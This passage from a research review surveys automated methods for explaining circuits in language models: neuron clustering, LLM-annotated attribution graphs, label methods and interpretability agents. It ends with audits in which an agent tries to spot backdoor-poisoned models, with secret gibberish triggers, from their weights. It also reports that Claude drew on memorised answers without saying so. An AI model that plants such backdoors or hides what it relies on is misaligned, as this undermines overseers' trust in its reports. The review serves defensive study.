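Arora and colleagues ran all the steps together on the 50 capital questions, divided the neurons into 64 groups and set each group to zero in turn. The table shows the model's most likely answer to three questions after four of these ablations. The group "not[Warwick geography]" suppresses answers about a city in Rhode Island, so it serves as a rough control.

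| Group set to zero | Right answer: Austin | Right answer: Sacramento | Right answer: Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| not[Warwick geography] | Austin, 96.9% | Sacramento, 94.5% | Georgia, 62.9% |
| capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| state name bias | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |
| the group for the city in the question | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |

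Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model names the state on all three questions, as the label predicts. The label "state name bias" is right about the Atlanta question, which the model normally gets wrong by answering "Georgia". Ablating that group lowered "Georgia" to 34.0% and made the right answer the most likely. On the Sacramento question, however, the same ablation made the right answer less likely and did not reduce "California".

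Removing the "Dallas Texas" group made "Austin" much less likely, but it was still the top answer. The runner-up was "Oklahoma", which isn't a capital. In the earlier study, suppressing the hand-picked "Texas" neurons produced other capitals, possibly because the researchers could steer those neurons more strongly. Arora and colleagues conclude that ADAG matches the earlier results without human involvement and that its labels are accurate. This conclusion is fair for the group that matters most on these questions but too generous for the others.

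The short labels are also unstable. Group 8 is labelled "not[factual city answers]" in one listing and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. Some of the winning input descriptions are garbled. For example, the one for a group about Iowa mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City, although the city in the prompt was Cedar Rapids.

The computation scales well. On four GPUs, ADAG traced Llama's circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per problem. It also runs on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Arora and colleagues applied it to a case in which Llama sometimes gives harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons that, when steered, made such answers more or less common.

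### Grouping by descriptions alone

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a much simpler approach. They built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from transcoder features and had GPT-5 mini do the rest. It wrote a description of each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the descriptions in three phases:

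1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposed named supernodes.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50 and either assigned each one to a supernode or left it ungrouped.
3. It reviewed the result, merged equivalent supernodes, dropped irrelevant ones and moved features that were in the wrong place.

GPT-5 mini received no information about the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or their connections. The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585, whereas annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours.

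Patel and colleagues compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model a description of each supernode and two tasks. In feature detection, the model had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per supernode |
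|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The pipeline has a large lead in feature detection partly because GPT-5 mini had sorted the features by the same descriptions that the test uses. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their connections in the graph. The rise to 93.4% may also come from the test's design, because the wrong options are always ungrouped features, and once the pipeline has grouped everything relevant, only unrelated features are left. Text detection is the fairer comparison, and people and the pipeline did about equally well on it.

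The researchers then tested the pipeline on 100 two-step questions, 50 about states and 50 about countries. For 97 of them, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three graphs it missed the relevant features, and the third contained none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it. This is a strong result, but on a task that researchers already understood well. The instructions to GPT-5 mini may also have helped, since they include neighbouring states as an example of what to keep.

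Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on Gemma's own neurons, using ADAG's code to build the graphs. GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. The difference is partly due to the set-up. Each neuron graph kept 150 units and each feature graph about 45, so the neuron graphs contained more units with little influence. But the neuron graphs also lacked some important groups. On a question about Burlington, for example, only the feature graph had a "Vermont" supernode. Neurons can therefore be harder to label than learned features, even though they can form circuits that are just as small.

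Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to group features into supernodes instead. A language model writes probe prompts that have the same form as the original prompt but target particular concepts. A program then assigns each feature to a supernode based on how it responds to the probes. To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo swap their features between prompts and compare the effect with that of swapping the same number of random features, distributed the same way over layers. This control, which is not reported for ADAG's ablations or Patel and colleagues' steering tests, helps separate the effect of a concept from that of disturbing the model in general.

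### Why arithmetic is harder

Earlier attribution graphs had shown that language models add numbers along two parallel pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see whether it would find this structure, but it didn't. When a language model sorted the names of all 1,885 supernodes, 65% referred to surface tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to saying a number. Only 12 supernodes had names that referred to any part of an arithmetic mechanism. Other names included "year digits" and "digits and currency".

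These supernodes still scored well, with 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. Features that respond to the digit 4 form a coherent group, but identifying them doesn't explain how the model adds.

One likely cause is that the pipeline describes each feature from five texts of any kind. Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled addition features for the same reason. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem when they looked for last-digit neurons in Llama by tracing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and telling the program the last digit of each answer. For each digit, they looked for a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. They measured this by the probability that a random sum with that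 ending has a higher contribution than a random sum without it. They found a neuron for each of the ten digits with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 0.5 would mean no relation.

The two studies used different models and units, so they don't show whether the pipeline would have found these neurons in Llama. But Arora and colleagues' search worked because they already knew which property to look for, whereas automatic annotation also has to discover the property.

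### Better labels from weights and circuits

If labels inside circuits are often poor, information from the circuit might improve them. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this with two methods for transcoder features.

WeightLens labels a feature from weights alone, without a collection of texts or a language model. Every feature reads a fixed direction, and every token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers. Multiplying the two shows which tokens should activate the feature directly. WeightLens also adds tokens from the labels of earlier features that have unusually strong connections to this one. It then runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

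A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all" shows why the extra steps matter. The tokens that best match its direction are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature. WeightLens finds the right word through a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 that does match "all".

The single-token check can also reject good candidates. Another feature responds to code that draws plots, and an earlier feature for "plots" connects strongly to it. The word "plots" alone doesn't activate the later feature, so WeightLens drops that word and keeps only "receptor", another word the feature responds to.

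CircuitLens handles features that depend on context. It draws examples from the whole range of a feature's activations, traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention, and hides all other text from the explainer. It also groups the examples by the earlier features and attention heads that caused them, describes each group and combines the descriptions. One feature in layer 12 fires on words that seem to have little in common. After CircuitLens hid the irrelevant text, words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter" remained, which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

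A fuller version of CircuitLens also uses the tokens that a feature helps the model write. For example, a feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, and it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the labels with a set of tests called FADE. *Clarity* is high if text that a language model writes from the label activates the feature much more than ordinary text does. *Purity* is high if the feature fires only on text that fits the label. *Faithfulness* is high if steering the feature makes the labelled concept more or less common in the model's output. FADE's faithfulness is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. The table shows their published scores, averaged over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. The two comparisons used partly different sets of features, so each has its own baseline.

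| Method | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples (baseline for WeightLens) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Strongest examples (baseline for CircuitLens) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens with outputs, same text collection | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens with outputs, 1% as much text | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

WeightLens gives clearer labels but lower purity, because it picks out specific words and misses whatever else activates the feature. It also works for only a minority of features in newer models: 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 59% in GPT-2 Small. The features it can't label tend to get poor labels from other methods too. CircuitLens made labels much clearer without lowering purity when it used the same text as the baseline. With 1% of the text, it matched the baseline's clarity but not its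 purity.

Faithfulness stayed close to zero for every method. Labels made by tracing what causes a feature to fire, and even which words it helps to produce, did not predict the effects of steering it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a transcoder feature supplies only a small part of what the model writes to the residual stream and other features can make up for a change. They suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits instead, which is how ADAG tests its labels.

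CircuitLens also needs much more computing than ordinary labelling. Analysing 1,000 features takes about 8 GPU-hours, or 12 if it also examines the next five tokens the model generates. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 transcoder features each, so covering the whole model at the 12-hour rate would take around 5,000 GPU-hours. It makes more sense to analyse only the features that appear in a circuit someone wants to understand.

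### What people still decide

Programs can now find the units in a circuit, estimate their connections, group them, draft labels and score them. People still make several choices that affect the result.

Tracing a circuit requires choosing which behaviour to study. The capital questions work well partly because researchers designed them to need exactly one intermediate step. Patel and colleagues tried to automate this choice too. They annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each, and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. People then reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water. As Gemma keeps writing, it produces "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest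 that Gemma was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features may just reflect the phrase, and Patel and colleagues report no steering experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers also choose how much to prune. Patel and colleagues used two thresholds, one leaving 40 to 80 features and the other about 585, and a step that the program prunes away can't appear in any supernode. Arora and colleagues' 0.5% cut-off and list of 12 excluded neurons have a similar effect.

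In ADAG, the researcher also chooses the number of groups. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for the capital questions and 20 for the medical case, without a rule that others could apply to a new task. CircuitLens finds the number of groups itself, but a person has to set how similar examples must be to be grouped together. At one setting, the examples for a colour feature form a single group. At a slightly stricter one, they split into white clothes and green or black containers, and the other examples, such as a grey mouse, belong to no group.

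Patel and colleagues make such decisions in their pipeline's instructions to GPT-5 mini. They tell it to keep features that promote a word separate from features that represent it, to prefer specific names, and never to group features by grammatical pattern. The last rule makes graphs about capitals easier to read. But three of the 15 human-annotated graphs concern subject-verb agreement, and there the rule could easily cause the pipeline to leave out the features that make the verb plural.

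## Can AI agents replace the human circuit analyst?

ADAG and similar pipelines run the same steps on every circuit. Human analysts instead choose each experiment based on the results of the last one, as Wang and colleagues did when they worked backwards from the name mover heads. Since 2024, researchers have built agents intended to work this way. A language model proposes an explanation, picks an experiment from a set of tools, reads the result and decides what to test next.

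### An agent for vision units

An early example is MAIA, the agent for vision models that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. *AnyBottle* (2026), a later study that uses MAIA to label visual concepts, prints a compact version of the agent's instructions. They amount to a loop:

1. The agent receives the real images that activate the unit most, with the activations.
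2. It writes a short Python program that generates new images from text or edits existing ones, usually one to three at a time.
3. The program runs these images through the network and returns the unit's activation on each, with a map of where it fired.
4. The agent revises its hypothesis and designs another experiment. When it is confident, or after 25 rounds, it writes a description and short labels.

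A captioner such as MILAN works only from the original images, which may be why human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions. But MAIA also runs on a far stronger model, so the preference doesn't show how much running experiments contributed. A better baseline would give the same model similar evidence without letting it choose the experiments.

### Six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues ran that comparison on circuits in language models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They used six circuits that human researchers had already explained, ranging from 8 attention heads that complete acronyms in GPT-2 small to 64 heads that track which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B. Two were indirect object circuits, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M.

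Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so it didn't have to find the circuit. It studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could look up a head's attention pattern, patch in activations from another prompt, or apply the *logit lens*, which converts activations from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. It could also write its own prompts, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which it used to test whether one head's role depended on giving.

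The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published description best matched each of the agent's.

In the one-shot baseline, Claude received the output of the same tools on 10 of the prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for patching, and had to give an explanation straight away. The baseline did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the experts but didn't match them consistently.

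Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it tests its hypotheses on new prompts, which the score doesn't measure. This defence is reasonable, but better experiments should sometimes lead to better answers, and the score may be too coarse to detect them. The judge picks from a short list. For the circuit that compares years, the list has only two entries, so guessing would be right about half the time.

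### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

Claude may also have memorised the answers. When the researchers asked it about the indirect object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the groups of heads with their layer and head numbers, although it put one head in two groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit.

Memorisation was hard to notice during the analysis. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. They also contained mistakes, which might suggest independent work. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude didn't acknowledge knowing the published result but could guess a similar algorithm without experiments. Few circuits have been studied well, and their explanations resemble one another, so an informed guess can come close to the published explanation.

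The published labels are sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received its highest attention in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, since a head with no such preference would seldom pick that one token out of a long passage. But it doesn't describe the other 58% of cases, and a judge that treats it as the right answer would penalise an agent for reporting them. In the box-tracking circuit, both systems also found heads that didn't consistently fit their published role of fetching the object's name.

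To find out how far Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted the results of its experiments on the indirect object circuit. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

Both systems got much worse once α exceeded 0.7. The noise would have made little difference if Claude were only reciting from memory, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

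Below that level, accuracy hardly fell, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.9 of its attention and every other token almost none. At α = 0.7, "Mary" gets about 0.27 and a random token gets 0.63. One such prompt is misleading, but over ten prompts the false peak moves between tokens while the real one stays on the indirect object. Claude could therefore have recovered the pattern from the evidence, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. The test also can't rule out a mixture, in which Claude took the hypothesis from memory and used the experiments only to confirm it.

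### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert labels. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanges the value and output weights, which determine what it copies. The distance between the heads is

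½ (D₁ + D₂),

where D₁ and D₂ measure how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over 40 prompts. Both are zero if nothing changes. The distances give each grouping a silhouette score, the measure that Arora and colleagues used for groups of neurons, where higher means more clearly separated groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average (best) | One-shot, average (best) |
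|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The experts' groups score higher than random ones on every circuit, so the measure is informative. On average, the agent's groups score between the two. They trail the experts' groups most on box tracking, the largest circuit and the one where automation would save the most work. On the other circuits, the agent's best run sometimes beats the experts, but scores vary so much between runs that a user would need several runs and a way to choose among them. The swap score could help with that choice, because on four of the five circuits,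 groupings that scored higher also agreed better with the published ones.

Even the experts' scores are low, and on coloured objects they are barely above zero. Part of the reason may be that two heads can do the same job while reading and writing different directions in the residual stream, so swapping them would do damage even though their roles match. Conversely, two heads that hardly affect the output will look interchangeable whatever they do. The test also checks only how heads are grouped, so a correct group gets the same score whether its name is right or wrong.

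### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorisation is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 small transformers whose circuits are known by design. Each transformer follows a short program, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Further training makes its weights resemble those of an ordinary model. The researchers labelled each of 163 components with one of five roles and a sentence about what it does. They left out the indirect object task because an agent might remember it.

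Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The table gives the results with four language models. Human raters scored the soundness of the test plans on a sample of 17 components.

| Model | Role correct | Description quality (0–1) | Task correct | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
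|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and a model could score 44% by always naming it. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model's are far from perfect.

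The three stronger models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, though it tested the hypotheses less thoroughly. Better software tools could fix many of the coding errors, most of which were problems such as mismatched array sizes.

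The experiments did help here. Without the testing stage, the share of tasks that Gemini identified fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's fell from 75% to 65%. But identifying the task is weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because the agent also sees five examples of inputs and outputs. An agent that sees (2, 4, 6) become (6, 12, 18) can guess, without examining the circuit, that the model multiplies each number by the length of the list.

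In a comparison on 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same language model, but it was worse at explaining components. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the model in the other 4.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. The circuit comes from a 2025 paper that shares an author with this study and appeared after the models' reported training cut-offs. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct and 2 partly correct, compared with 6 and 3 for GPT-5.4. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got 7 of the 10 wrong. It often assumed that a component mattered because the logit lens showed the answer there, even though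 intervening on the component had little effect. An agent that does well on small artificial circuits may therefore not do well on a naturally trained one. The researchers recommend using agents as assistants and keeping their failed experiments visible to a person.

It is also unclear how much agents gain from looking inside a model. According to Barez and colleagues, current tools such as activation oracles bring agents no clear benefit, and some agents study only the model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders may be an exception, since they helped some of Anthropic's agents diagnose an oddly behaving Haiku model.

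### Reading weights without running the model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify, from a plain list of a small network's weights, what the network had learned to do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute over three days. They took four networks that each play a simple video game and showed Astra the weights of each one three times. Astra named the right game every time, and so did Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

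Most of the answer was in the first layer. These networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. Training changes the weights for a square only if something appears there, so the size of the first-layer weights shows where each kind of object occurs. A person who plots these weights can see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

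To test whether Astra could recover more than a game's layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the asteroid's path through moving hazards but never noticed that the ship was firing them, and it called the game Frogger. In one run on the third game, Astra did infer that "up" and "down" fire shots, because the weights for those actions were strong even though the player never left the middle row.

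Astra's mistakes resemble those of neuron labels based on activating text, which also give more information about what a unit responds to than about what it does.

Memory is a confound here as well. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without the class names. One had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude recognised the dataset and the two groups. Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the split in the weights, but it named the classes from the usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook an accurate satellite-image classifier for one trained on CIFAR-10's animals. The reordering test helps distinguish what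 Claude read in the weights from what it remembered about the dataset, though these are mostly single runs with one model.

An agent that already knows the field's methods is less of a problem than one that already knows its answers. In the MIT study, Astra multiplied weight matrices in small language models to find attention heads that copy earlier text, a published technique that the prompt never mentioned. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks such abilities probably emerged only because the model was trained on earlier experiments by people. A human analyst learns the technique in much the same way, and applying it to an unfamiliar network still takes analysis.

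Agents can recover a complete mechanism when the network is simple enough. Goworek and colleagues asked two agents, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate a network that plays Breakout into a Python program. The agents could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, a far stronger result than a plausible description. However, Astra had written the network's weights itself, and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero. The network was in effect a compiled program, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly all the weights in use.

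Agents have had much less success with language models. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. The best of them could read small networks but couldn't yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

Goworek and colleagues ran a test closer to a safety audit. They trained two language models with 190 million parameters each, one poisoned to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights, without running any code. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, though 7 of 10 could easily be luck. In the first case, Astra relied on some rarely used tokens that had clearly changed during training. It took them for the trigger, but they probably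 came from the gibberish. It never found the keyword. On a harder test with small add-ons to a language model, some of which contained a hidden backdoor, it did no better than chance, and none of its 64 attempts identified either the keyword or what the backdoor did.
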